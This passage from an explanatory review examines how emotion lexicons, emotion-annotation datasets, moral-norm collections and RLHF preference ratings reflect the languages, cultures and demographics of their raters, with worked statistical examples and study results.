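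Affective norms can miss these preferences altogether. In the English list by Warriner and colleagues, American raters found both "excited" and "relaxing" extremely pleasant, with valence scores of 8.11 and 8.19. A program can't learn from those scores which state a reader would rather be in. "Calm" and "dull" have the same arousal score, 1.67.

### The same words rated in several languages

Many teams have translated ANEW, the American list from 1999, and collected new ratings from native speakers, while others have built their own lists. Warriner and colleagues compared their English ratings with those from several of these lists.

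| List compared with the 2013 English ratings | Shared words | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (ANEW) | 1,029 | .953 | .759 | .795 |
| Spanish | 1,023 | .924 | .692 | .833 |
| Portuguese | 1,023 | .924 | .635 | .774 |
| Dutch | 3,701 | .847 | .575 | not available |
| Finnish | 203 | .956 | not available | not available |

The arousal correlations range from .575 to .759, but the highest is between two English lists. Across languages, the range is .575 to .692. Two groups of Americans thirteen years apart already disagree quite a lot about arousal, and changing the language adds to that disagreement, while agreement about valence drops only a little.

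Warriner and colleagues argue that researchers can therefore use English ratings for a language that has none. They note that arousal ratings correlated more strongly across languages than between men and women, or between other groups of raters, in their own data. That comparison makes translated ratings look better than they are, because the groups were small and their noisy averages lowered the correlations between them. The correlation with the English ANEW ratings is a fairer benchmark, and every other language in the table has a lower correlation on arousal.

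Noise can't explain all the disagreement. For the *Mexican Spanish adaptation for the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW)*, about 65 volunteers rated each word. Their ratings correlated with the American ones at .90 for valence but only .50 for arousal. Arousal ratings from random halves of the Mexican raters correlated at .89, which implies a reliability of about .94 for the full sample. Even if the American arousal ratings were only as reliable as those of Warriner and colleagues (.689), two lists that measured the same thing should correlate at about √(.94 × .689) = .80.

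The Mexican raters seem to have used the arousal scale differently from the raters of the 2013 English list. A linear fit on valence explains 69% of the variation in the Mexican arousal ratings, with unpleasant words rated as more arousing, compared with about 3% in the English ratings. Unpleasant words may agitate Mexicans more, or the raters may have read the translated scale as a question about tension. If they did, part of the gap reflects how "arousal" was translated rather than how people respond to the listed words.

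People who share a language can also rate words differently. The Mexican arousal ratings correlated at .59 with Spain's, .67 with Argentina's and .78 with Portugal's. Some words also have different meanings across countries. For example, *pasta* is food in Mexico but also slang for money in Spain and Argentina.

### Large gaps behind a high correlation

As with men's and women's ratings, a high correlation between languages can hide sharp differences on individual words. Suppose speakers of two languages rate ten words for valence. They agree exactly on nine of them, which score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. One group rates the tenth word, "surprise", 7 (clearly pleasant), and the other rates it 4 (slightly unpleasant). The correlation between the two lists is still about .94, as high as most of the valence correlations between real languages.

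If valence ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and American and Mexican ratings correlate at .90, predictions of Mexican scores from American ones will typically be off by about 0.9 points (2 × √(1 − .90²)). If the errors follow a normal curve, about one word in twenty, or roughly 50 of the 1,028 words in the Mexican list, will be off by more than 1.7 points.

The cultural difference for "surprise" is real but milder. In *Two Sides of Emotion*, Koreans gave it an average negativity rating of 2.43, Chinese participants 2.38, Canadians 2.21 and Americans 1.82. Only the Americans differed significantly from the rest. Participants as a whole rated surprise as more positive than negative, so the difference is one of degree. Vocabulary can show sharper contrasts. *The Meaning of Emotion* (2019), a statement by the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History about the colexification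 study, reports that Austronesian languages associate "surprise" with "fear", while Tai-Kadai languages associate it with "hope" and "want".

The close agreement on valence does not extend to every judgment about emotion words. *Emotional Prototypicality Ratings for 636 Chinese Words* reports people's ratings of how typical each word is as an example of emotion. These ratings correlated with those for the equivalent words in other languages at only .53 to .64.

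### English ratings copied into other languages

Collecting ratings in every language would be slow and expensive, but translation is cheap. For *Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages*, Buechel, Rücker and Hahn (2020) spent 160 euros translating the words rated by Warriner and colleagues with Google's translation service. They then copied each word's score to its translation, so German *Sonnenschein* received the score for "sunshine".

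For each language, they then trained a small neural network to predict the copied scores from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. They used the network to score every word that had an embedding. The resulting lexicons have from about 100,000 to more than 2 million entries. They also include scores for joy, anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Most of these trace back to a program that had converted the English ratings of valence, arousal and dominance into emotion scores. A Croatian or Turkish score for disgust may therefore be based on ratings by American crowdworkers who were never asked about disgust.

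Human ratings were available for 12 of the languages, including English. The lexicons' scores correlated with these ratings at an average of .85 for valence, .74 for dominance and .65 for arousal. Valence correlations were high even for languages with fewer resources, at .84 for Indonesian and .81 for Croatian. Arousal scores were less reliable, with correlations falling to .50 for Greek and .44 on one of two Chinese lists.

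Copied scores alone correlated with human ratings at about .80 for valence and .52 for arousal, and the neural network in the second step raised these correlations to .87 and .65. Buechel and colleagues take the larger gain for arousal as a sign that arousal varies more than valence between a word and its translation. The network can correct some of these differences because it learns from text in the target language. If a translated word has the wrong score but mostly appears in the same contexts as words with the right scores, the network will tend to move its score towards theirs.

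Their strongest defence is that the English-based lexicon matched human ratings better than a model trained on ratings in the language itself in 17 of 30 cases. They suggest that the English list's much greater length makes up for translation errors. Their lexicons also sometimes agreed with a human list better than two human lists agreed with each other, as happened for arousal in four of six comparisons. This can be a low standard, since the two Chinese lists correlated at only .48, but it does show that local ratings have faults too.

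The other 79 languages had no human ratings to check against. Buechel and colleagues instead compared the network's scores with the copied ones, and valence correlated above .7 in 56 of the 91 languages. This test can detect poor translation or poor embeddings, but not differences in how speakers feel about a word, because both sets of scores come from the same English ratings. If speakers of a language found a word shameful that Americans found pleasant, the two sets could agree perfectly and both be wrong. Buechel and colleagues argue that the test is still a good proxy, because languages that scored well on it also tended to score well against human ratings. For valence, the correlation between the two results was .54 across just 12 languages, none of them African or South Asian.

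The NRC lexicons are available in more than 100 languages through automatic translation. In *Practical and Ethical Considerations*, Mohammad warns that the translations contain errors, that some language pairs are worse than others, and that cultures can attach different emotions to the same concept. The argument for using the translations is that several studies have found most associations to be fairly consistent across many language pairs.

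That fits the evidence as a claim about most words and about valence. It is a weaker justification for translating the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which assigns specific emotions to words based on about five answers per word. Translation also copies the lexicon's mistakes and prejudices. Unless someone removes it, the entry linking "mosque" with anger will pass into the languages of Muslim-majority countries, though very few speakers of those languages had any say in it.

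### Comparing languages through embeddings

Correlating word lists requires words that have close translations. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, avoided matching the rated words one by one. They used separate lists of rated words in English, Polish and French to find the direction in each language's embeddings along which a rating, such as valence, rises most steeply. They then measured the angle between the directions, using embeddings that other researchers had aligned so that translations lie close together. The cosine of this angle is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

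| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | .87 to .89 | .79 to .82 | .64 to .72 |
| English and French | .69 to .80 | .64 to .73 | not available |
| Polish and French | .64 to .75 | .65 to .74 | not available |

These are 95% intervals for the cosines. English and Polish again agree most on valence. The French list has only 1,031 words, compared with 4,905 in Polish and 13,915 in English, and a direction estimated from fewer words is less accurate. The lower figures for French therefore don't necessarily mean that French speakers feel more differently.

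To interpret the differences, Sikora and colleagues looked at the words furthest towards each language's side. For arousal, the Polish side had words for killing and illness, the English side had words for art, colour and sightseeing, and the French side had words for family, longing and kindness. For dominance, the Polish side had words for monarchs and warlords, and the English side had words for kitchens, meals and reports.

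These contrasts may come from the choice of texts rather than from national character. Several clusters consist of Polish towns, American counties or surnames from Quebec. One English cluster contains "unblocked", "indeffed" and a username, apparently from Wikipedia editors' discussions of banned accounts. Embeddings reflect the texts they are trained on, so if the Polish texts contain more war history and the English ones more tourism, the directions will differ even if readers of both languages feel the same. Sikora and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate culture from the choice of texts, the make-up of the word lists or flaws in the alignment. They offer the contrasts as hypotheses, which researchers could test by asking bilingual people to rate matched words.

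## Experiments on labelling emotion in texts

"Sick" is an unpleasant word on its own, but a comment that calls a guitar solo sick is praise. Ratings of single words miss this, so developers also pay people to label whole sentences and posts. In *GoEmotions* (2020), Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues collected labels for about 58,000 English comments from Reddit. Raters chose from 27 emotions, including admiration, annoyance and grief, or marked a comment as neutral. All 82 raters were native English speakers from India.

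For Google Research's *GoEmotions* dataset, three raters read each comment without seeing its author, the forum or the conversation around it. They had to pick the emotions the writer expressed, and could pick several if reasonably confident. If no two of them agreed on any emotion, two more people rated the comment. At least two raters shared a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more did so for only 31%. According to the dataset's documentation, the files for training models contain only comments on which at least two raters agreed. This excludes about 3,700 comments.

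Many Reddit users are American, so the raters and the writers often came from different countries. A rater might mislabel a comment because they didn't know a slang term or missed a joke about American football, and would change the label after hearing an explanation. A rater might also understand every word but have a different sense of how rude a blunt reply is. An explanation wouldn't change that label, which may accurately record the way many people in India would take the comment, even if it is wrong about the writer.

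Google Research acknowledges that the raters' background probably affects both the labels and the models trained on them. Demszky and colleagues defend their choice by citing a study in which Indian and American English speakers' judgments of emotion largely followed the same dimensions. That study concerned tone of voice, so it offers little reassurance about slang. The mismatch is a good reason for caution, but GoEmotions had no American raters, so it contains no evidence of how many labels the mismatch changed. To measure that, researchers would need Indians and Americans to label the same comments. CuLEmo, a later dataset, has labels from several countries.

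The raters also differed among themselves. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, compared the number of emotion labels each rater chose with the number others chose for the same comments. Half of the 76 raters they could compare were within about 0.1 labels of their colleagues' average, but one chose nearly two more labels per comment than the others did. Raters also varied in whether they marked similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, together. All the raters came from India, so none of this variation can reflect a difference between India and the United States.

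### What a majority vote removes

Suppose a fifth of the people in a pool of raters would read a comment as sarcastic. If three of them label it and a label needs two votes, the sarcastic reading survives only about 10% of the time:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If nobody in the pool would read the comment that way, the sarcastic reading never appears, and the raters seem to agree perfectly.

Reducing labels to a majority vote can discard the views of many annotators. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) examined a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators and found that the majority vote agreed very little with more than 450 of them. Some of the 450 may have been careless, and their individual agreement scores are rough because each person gave only about 40 labels. Still, it would be surprising if almost a third of the annotators had done the job badly.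 In other data, the majority vote on joy and sadness represented most annotators about equally well.

A majority vote also hides why people disagreed. Suppose one annotator marks a sentence as both fear and anticipation, a second marks only fear, and a third sees no emotion. For another sentence, two annotators mark fear and the third marks anticipation. Fear gets two votes and anticipation gets one in both cases, so the majority label is fear. But one annotator saw a mixture of emotions in the first sentence, whereas the annotators of the second disagreed about which emotion it expressed. Öhman and colleagues point out that publishing the share of votes for each emotion doesn't solve this, because the shares are identical too. To preserve the difference, a dataset has to include each annotator's answers. Developers can then train a model to predict each annotator's answers separately, as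 *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) proposes, which preserves more of the minority's readings.

### Changing who does the labelling

Ding, You and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, tested whether a different group of annotators would produce different labels. They took 500 short clips from MOSEI, an existing dataset of YouTube videos of people talking, and also prepared each clip as text alone, sound alone and silent video. They recruited 1,034 Americans through Prolific and kept the answers of 886. Each person rated the speaker's attitude, not their own opinion, in 30 items on a scale from −3 (highly negative) to 3 (highly positive).

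Older annotators gave slightly higher ratings, by 0.0045 points per year of age. At that rate, people 40 years apart would differ by 0.18 points on a scale that spans six points. The gap between women and other annotators was 0.066 points. Both effects were statistically significant but tiny. Ethnicity had no significant effect on its own.

The main result comes from a different analysis, in which the researchers divided the annotators into 16 groups by age and gender and varied how much each group counted towards the labels. They searched for the two weightings that brought the new labels closest to MOSEI's original ones and took them furthest away. They then measured how often three sentiment classifiers, all trained on the original labels, correctly told positive clips from negative ones.

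| Labels used for scoring | MulT | MAG-BERT | MAG-XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MOSEI labels | 79.1% | 81.1% | 86.1% |
| New labels, closest mix | 77.8% | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| New labels, US population mix | 77.0% | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| New labels, furthest mix | 72.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| Women only | 76.8% | 74.6% | 75.4% |
| Everyone except women | 73.2% | 74.2% | 72.6% |
| Annotators under 30 | 75.6% | 74.6% | 75.4% |
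| Annotators 30 or over | 77.2% | 74.8% | 75.6% |

MulT's accuracy fell by 4.9 points from the closest mix of annotators to the furthest, while the other two classifiers lost 4.1 and 3.7. Ding and colleagues note that this is more than the improvement reported for most new classifiers over their predecessors. But the furthest mix is a worst case found by computer search, and no real project would recruit it by accident. Weighting the annotators to resemble the US population changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points compared with the closest mix.

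Even in the worst case, part of the drop is probably noise. Each version of a clip had about 15 ratings, fewer than the number of groups, so a mix that favours a few small groups may rest on one or two people's answers. The comparison by gender has the same problem, because women supplied 73% of the ratings, or about 11 per clip, leaving only about four from everyone else. Averages of four ratings are noisier, so a classifier will match them less often. A control with randomly formed groups of the same sizes would have shown how much of the drop to expect by chance.

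The researchers conclude that such systems work better for younger, white and female people. The table supports this only partly, since all three classifiers were slightly more accurate against the labels of annotators aged 30 or over, though they did worse with that group on other measures, which use the full scale. MAG-XLNet lost 9.5 points when the researchers replaced the original labels with labels from new people, even with the closest mix of new annotators. It had apparently learned habits of the original annotators that have little to do with age or gender.

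*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) compared men's and women's labels in four datasets and mostly found no gender differences. Two of the datasets concerned feelings. One had 1,000 news headlines rated for six emotions and for valence, and the other was the sentiment dataset discussed above, in which the majority vote agreed poorly with the labels of hundreds of annotators. The researchers randomly reassigned the annotators' genders thousands of times and checked whether the real gap between men and women was larger than the gaps this produced.

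No difference between men's and women's ratings of the headlines was significant. This is very weak evidence that they agree, because only three men and three women rated the headlines. Six people can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the split by gender would show the largest gap one time in ten by chance alone.

The sentiment data, with 736 men and 744 women, provide a much better test. In these data, men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", while women more often chose neutral or the extremes (p = .02). The researchers decided what to test after looking at the charts, which makes a significant result easier to get. But Bellezza and colleagues had also found that women used both ends of the scale more than men did when rating single words, so the pattern may be real. The pattern would disappear if a developer reduced the ratings to positive and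 negative, as many do.

Women and men in the sentiment data also agreed equally well with the overall result, and neither group agreed significantly more with their own gender. So gender doesn't seem to explain why the majority vote represented so many of these annotators poorly.

In *Detecting gender differences in perception of emotion in crowdsourced data*, Memon, Dhamyal and colleagues (2019) had 3,343 people rate the emotion in 17,600 clips of speech. On average, women gave higher ratings than men for valence, arousal and dominance, whereas men gave higher ratings for valence and arousal to the single words in the study by Warriner and colleagues. But the word raters reported how a word made them feel, while the speech raters judged how a speaker felt. The speech raters also came from 80 countries, and if the women and men came from different ones, some of the gap could reflect nationality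 rather than gender. Together, these studies give no reason to expect one fixed "female" or "male" slant in emotion labels.

### Checking labels against the writers' own reports

All these experiments compare annotators with one another, so they can show that two groups differ, but not which group understood the writer better. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues recruited 123 American social media users, who supplied 729 of their own posts and labelled them using GoEmotions' 27 emotions and neutral.

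Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race (in-group annotators), and three differed from the writer on at least two of these (out-group annotators). Five language models also labelled every post. The researchers took a majority vote within each set of annotators and compared the result with the writer's labels.

| Labels from | Share of their labels that matched the writer's | Share of the writer's labels they found | Combined score (F1) |
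|---|---|---|---|
| In-group annotators | .38 | .29 | .32 |
| Out-group annotators | .36 | .24 | .28 |
| Language models | .38 | .50 | .40 |

These F1 scores are averages over the emotions, and a perfect score would be 1. In-group annotators did better than out-group annotators, and the difference was statistically significant. Without the vote, the gap was smaller, with individual in-group annotators averaging .30 and out-group annotators .28. Sharing the writer's background helped a little, but in-group annotators still missed most of what the writers reported.

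Many posts didn't contain enough information to show what the writer felt. One writer introduced a pet dove by name, with a smiley face, and labelled the post as love, excitement and optimism. A stranger of any background could easily miss the optimism. Posts that included "happy" or "thank you" were far easier to label.

Majority voting seems to have removed many of the human annotators' correct labels. Individual in-group annotators found 39% of the writer's emotions on average and out-group annotators 35%, compared with 29% and 24% after the vote. The remaining labels were somewhat more likely to be right, but for at least half of the posts, the out-group majority matched none of the writer's emotions. When three annotators choose from 28 emotions, they can easily pick different but similar ones, such as joy and excitement, and then neither gets a second vote.

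This may also help explain the language models' lead. Their labels were no more likely to be right than the in-group's, but the models identified many more of the writers' emotions. The models also agreed with one another more than people did, so a vote would keep more of their labels. They included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. Giving the models the writer's age, gender and race produced a statistically significant improvement, but the typical score stayed at .40.

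The writers' labels aren't perfect either. Some writers called a post neutral despite obvious signs of emotion, and Li and colleagues suspected that some labels were careless. The study also can't show whether age, gender or race was responsible for the in-group's advantage, because the groups were too small to separate them. But it shows that annotators who agree with one another may still be wrong about the writer, which matters for any dataset whose raters judged strangers' emotions.

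### Anger in African American Vernacular English

An annotator's background presumably matters most when the writer's way of speaking is unfamiliar to them. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) has its own grammatical rules. For example, "they be late" means they are usually late. Phrases that sound hostile to outsiders can be playful among its speakers, and some speakers use slurs and swear words without hostility.

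Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, studied 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. A program scored each tweet by how many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) it contained. The researchers sampled 875 tweets, about half with high scores and half with low ones. Twelve annotators labelled them. Three were African American speakers of AAVE (the in-group), and nine did not speak it (the out-group). Four of the annotators also co-wrote the study. The annotators marked each of seven emotions as absent, slightly present or strongly present.

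Agreement was low, with an average kappa of 0.32 between pairs of annotators. It was much higher for anger, at 0.71 within the in-group and 0.50 within the out-group. In-group annotators generally saw more emotion in the tweets, whatever the dialect, but out-group annotators saw disgust more often in tweets with many AAVE features. The groups also differed significantly on sadness, anger and fear.

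The in-group saw more anger overall than the out-group did, so the results don't fit a simple account in which outsiders see more anger. The groups differed partly in the cues linked to their labels. Out-group labels were more closely tied to slurs and profanity, while the strongest predictor of in-group labels was a grammatical feature, the use of "done" for completed actions, as in "she done left already".

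To test emotion classifiers, the researchers treated the in-group's labels as correct for tweets with many AAVE features, and all annotators' labels as correct for the rest. They then calculated false positive rates. Of the tweets that annotators judged not to be angry, SpanEmo, a popular classifier, marked 25% of those with few AAVE features as angry and 60% of those with many.

| Classifier | False anger: AAVE rate ÷ rate for other tweets |
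|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8 |
| Latimer (based on GPT-4o mini) | 2.6 |
| A RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions | 2.3 |
| SpanEmo | 2.3 |

GPT-4o mini and the RoBERTa model also falsely detected disgust more than twice as often in AAVE, and GPT-4o mini missed joy four times as often. The RoBERTa model learned from labels by raters in India, but that can't fully explain its errors, because GPT-4o mini had an even higher ratio for anger. All four classifiers generally agreed more with the out-group than with the in-group, except on love. They may have learned from web text or from annotators to treat swearing as a sign of anger, but this experiment doesn't show which.

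The exact rates may be unreliable. Only one or two people labelled each AAVE tweet, compared with an average of 3.4 for the others, so the two halves of the sample had different standards of correctness. Dorn and colleagues also counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo gave it a score as low as 0.05. A stricter threshold would lower both of SpanEmo's rates and could change the gap between them. The researchers also acknowledge that three people can't speak for all speakers of AAVE. But four classifiers made the same kind of mistake, so the problem is unlikely to come from one model's settings.

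If a moderation system used SpanEmo with these settings, it would falsely detect anger in about 600 of every 1,000 AAVE posts without anger, compared with about 250 of every 1,000 other posts without anger. Moderators might then delete more posts by African Americans or suspend more of their accounts. An employer that monitored staff messages might see African American employees as hostile, and a mental health service might misjudge its patients. The study measured errors on old tweets and didn't observe any of these effects. How much the errors harm people depends on what an organisation does with the classifier's output.

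In a test closer to monitoring, the researchers ran several classifiers on all 2.7 million tweets and compared the results with census data. Neighbourhoods with a higher share of African American residents had more predicted anger (a median correlation of .27) and slightly less predicted joy (−.10). This alone doesn't show that the classifiers were wrong, because nobody knows how angry the residents really were. Combined with the false positives, it suggests that a map of public mood made this way would show anger in some places partly because people there speak AAVE. Researchers use such tools. Among 21 recent papers with "emotion" in the title at four conferences, three used SpanEmo and two used the NRC lexicons.

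### Why small differences between people's groups can still matter

An annotator's age, gender or race is usually little help in predicting how that person will label a text. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* with 5,002 annotators who had judged whether online comments were toxic. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

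The researchers trained a model with a separate output for each annotator to learn individual labelling habits. They then added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random. The real groups gave no significant improvement over the basic model or the random groups. On women's labels, the basic model scored 62.2, compared with 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

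The data concerned toxicity, and the result for emotion could differ. The model had also seen each person's labels, about 22 on average, except those set aside for testing. If you know how someone labelled a dozen or more comments, learning that she is a woman may not help you predict her other labels, even if women and men differ on average. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can still help when you know nothing else about a person.

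Similar people can often disagree about the emotions in a text. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026) describes three women who labelled Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. All were in their mid-twenties, native English speakers and students of language technology or related fields, though they had grown up in different cultural settings. After reading the novel, they labelled 1,677 passages, mostly single sentences, with up to three of eight emotions each. The two who labelled most of the book listed the same emotion first for only 42% of the passages, and shared at least one emotion for 62%. For the passage in which the old man tells himself to chew his raw fish well, one annotator marked disgust, anger and anticipation, while the other marked anger and anticipation and added determination in her own words.

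The third woman assigned emotions to only 184 passages. Ohman and Koufakou concluded that she had not engaged fully with the task, rather than that she found little emotion in Hemingway. She had left most passages blank instead of choosing "no emotion", and the ones she did label weren't especially emotional. Counting her blanks as judgments would have made her seem to disagree sharply with the other annotators.

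Personality may explain some of what demographic categories miss. In *Persona-E²* (2026), a dataset of readers' emotional reactions to news, social media posts and life stories, annotators with similar personalities agreed more than those with different ones. How much background matters also depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, finds that demographic traits don't consistently explain differences in less socially charged tasks.

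None of this makes the composition of a panel harmless. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another see anger in a post. If the groups are the same size, membership explains only 1% of the variance in the labels:

(half the gap)² ÷ total variance = 0.05² ÷ 0.25 = 0.01

Someone guessing each person's answer from their group would be right 55% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. But if 101 people from the first group vote, the majority will report anger about 84% of the time, compared with about 16% for 101 people from the second group. Individual quirks largely cancel out in a big panel, leaving the tendency that its members share.

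With only three annotators, as in GoEmotions, the figures would be 57% and 43%, because chance plays a larger part. Hiring more people from the same group makes the labels more consistent, but the labels also reflect more closely how that group reads the texts.

How much the makeup of a panel matters depends on the size of the gap between groups. Ding and colleagues found a gender gap of 0.066 points, so changing the panel from 73% women to 50% would move the average by about 0.015 points (0.23 × 0.066), which is too little to notice. But that gap is an average over hundreds of clips, mostly reviews and opinions on ordinary subjects, and a few clips could have much larger gaps that cancel out. For posts in a dialect that most annotators don't speak, a general average is a poor guide, and a developer would need labels from people who speak it.

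## Judgments of right and wrong, and preference ratings

Researchers can sometimes check an emotion label by asking the person who wrote the post, but they can't check that way whether it is rude to run a blender at 5am. Developers still need such judgments, because a model that gives advice has to treat some actions as considerate and others as shameful. The judgments come from collections of social rules, lists of moral words and, above all, people who choose between a model's answers.

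### Social rules from 137 workers

The blender rule comes from a collection of about 292,000 "rules of thumb". For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) showed crowdworkers one-sentence situations and asked them to write one to five rules that each situation brought to mind. About 62,000 of the 104,000 situations were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly. The rest came from everyday stories and the Dear Abby advice column.

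Only 137 workers took part, so there were more than 2,000 rules per worker. Of these, 89% were white, 55% were women, and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Forbes and colleagues present the rules as norms of English-speaking North America.

Most word lists average several people's ratings, but each rule here is usually one person's sentence. Workers also labelled the rules, rating how good or bad the action was and estimating how many people would agree. There are about 365,000 sets of labels for 292,000 rules, so most rules have only one set and the labels rarely show disagreement between workers.

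Fifty workers labeled each of 400 of the rules so that groups could be compared. Women, city dwellers and more educated workers expected slightly more people to agree with a rule. On how good or bad an action was, only education made a significant difference, and it was tiny. This is weak evidence that the groups share the same morals, because workers had to copy the rule's verdict even if they disagreed with it. The public files also omit the workers' details. For *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), which reused the 400 rules, those details had to be requested from the dataset's creators.

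Crowdworkers with a similar demographic profile later wrote short narratives for *Moral Stories* (2020), using Social Chemistry's rules as prompts. A model trained on both datasets would seem to have two sources for a norm that came from only one.

### Dictionaries of moral words

Moral Foundations Theory, from social psychology, holds that people everywhere share five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Its proponents built a dictionary for measuring these concerns in text, choosing the words from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues. "Compassion" counts towards care, for example, and "duty" towards authority. According to *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, the dictionary's first version had about 32 words per concern and the second about 210.

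A later, extended version uses a crowd instead. Its makers recruited 854 Americans through Prolific, aiming to match the population on gender and politics, and kept the work of 510. Each person looked for one assigned foundation in news articles and highlighted the passages that reflected it. A word's score for a foundation is the number of times people assigned that foundation highlighted the word, divided by the number of times they saw it. For example, if people looking for care and harm saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, it scores 0.8.

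A word's score in the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary records how readily Americans connect it with a category chosen by the researchers. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (Malik, Youk and colleagues, 2025) used the same annotation platform but asked the crowd to look for categories from a rival theory. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary also takes each word's positive or negative tone from an existing sentiment program, so associations from an emotion lexicon can enter a moral one.

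### Volunteers relabel existing datasets

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to find out whose judgments such resources match. The researchers put 300 examples from Social Chemistry and 300 from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset, on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in studies to learn about themselves. In return for their labels, participants could see how their answers compared with those of an AI system and of people like them. The study drew 1,096 participants from 87 countries.

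The researchers averaged each demographic group's answers to each example and correlated these averages with the dataset's labels and with the outputs of several models, including GPT-4.

| Group | Acceptability ratings | Social Chemistry | GPT-4 on acceptability | Dynahate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lived longest in an English-speaking country | 8,289 | .76 | .74 | .70 |
| Lived longest in a "Confucian" country | 528 | .75 | .74 | .47 |
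| Lived longest in Protestant Europe | 706 | .65 | .67 | .40 |
| Lived longest in Latin America | 281 | .45 | .47 | .39 |
| White | 3,102 | .73 | .70 | .69 |
| Asian | 1,160 | .66 | .63 | .57 |
| Black | 465 | .61 | .57 | .56 |
| College education | 4,489 | .74 | .69 | .66 |
| Education below high school | 406 | .56 | .59 | .37 |
| Aged 20 to 30 | 4,066 | .74 | .70 | .65 |
| Aged 30 to 40 | 870 | .66 | .61 | .48 |
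| Native English speakers | 7,338 | .76 | .71 | .70 |
| Other native languages | 2,157 | .62 | .64 | .46 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models align best with Western, White, college-educated and younger people, and less well with non-binary people and non-native English speakers. "English-speaking" would be more accurate than "Western", since people from Protestant Europe aligned less with Social Chemistry than people from Confucian countries did.

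The second column of the table suggests another problem. The groups with high correlations mostly supplied far more ratings. White participants gave about ten ratings per example and Black participants about one and a half. As with the word ratings, noisier averages lower the correlations. A more general form of the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the effect from k, the number of ratings per example, and a, the agreement between two members of the group:

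reliability = k × a ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × a)

Agreement was .55 among White participants and .52 among Black participants, so the reliabilities are about .93 and .63. Dividing each group's correlation with Social Chemistry by the square root of its reliability gives about .76 for White participants and .77 for Black participants. On this rough estimate, noise explains the whole gap between the two groups. After the same correction, the correlation is .77 for native English speakers and .68 for other participants, so the difference by language seems less likely to be due to noise.

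The volunteers were people with internet access and an interest in taking the test, not a random sample of any population. Each gave about 18 acceptability ratings, so the figures for Black participants probably come from about 25 people. The researchers also picked examples likely to divide opinion, so the correlations are a poor guide to how far groups agree about everyday conduct.

The results for age and gender give little support to Santy and colleagues' suggestion that datasets match the people who annotated them. The largest age group among Social Chemistry's annotators was 30 to 39, yet participants in their twenties matched the dataset better than those in their thirties. Men and women matched it almost equally well (.73 and .74). The GPT-4 column is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the 2023 version.

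### How a choice between two answers trains a model

Social Chemistry's workers wrote their judgments as sentences, but preference raters only choose between answers. For example, if a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss," a rater might choose between an answer that offers the comfort of faith and one that says healing takes time.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of the predecessor to ChatGPT, InstructGPT, sets out the procedure. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking supplied a set of pairs. Developers then trained a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. The difference between two scores stands for the chance that a rater prefers the first:

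chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model but learn from the same kind of comparison.

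The update can turn a modest majority into a near-certainty. In an invented example, 60% of raters belong to a group in which 90% prefer the secular answer, and the rest belong to a group in which 20% do. Overall, 62% prefer it (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2), which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.49. If the model starts out giving both answers equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the secular answer by e^(0.49 ÷ 0.1), or about 134. The model then gives the secular answer more than 99% of the time, although 38% of raters preferred the other.

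*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues on similar grounds that pooling valid disagreements is a choice about values, because it determines which readings the model can still learn.

### What laboratories have disclosed about their raters

A few early projects described the people who made these choices.

| Project | Where the raters came from | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | More often the US than elsewhere | 21 answered a survey; 62% women |
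| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 53% Southeast Asia, 17% US | About 40 contractors; 75% under 35; 90% with a degree |
| Anthropic, early chatbot data (2022) | All US | 68% White; about 80% aged 45 or under |
| DeepMind, Sparrow (2022) | All UK | 81% White; 54% women; English as first language |

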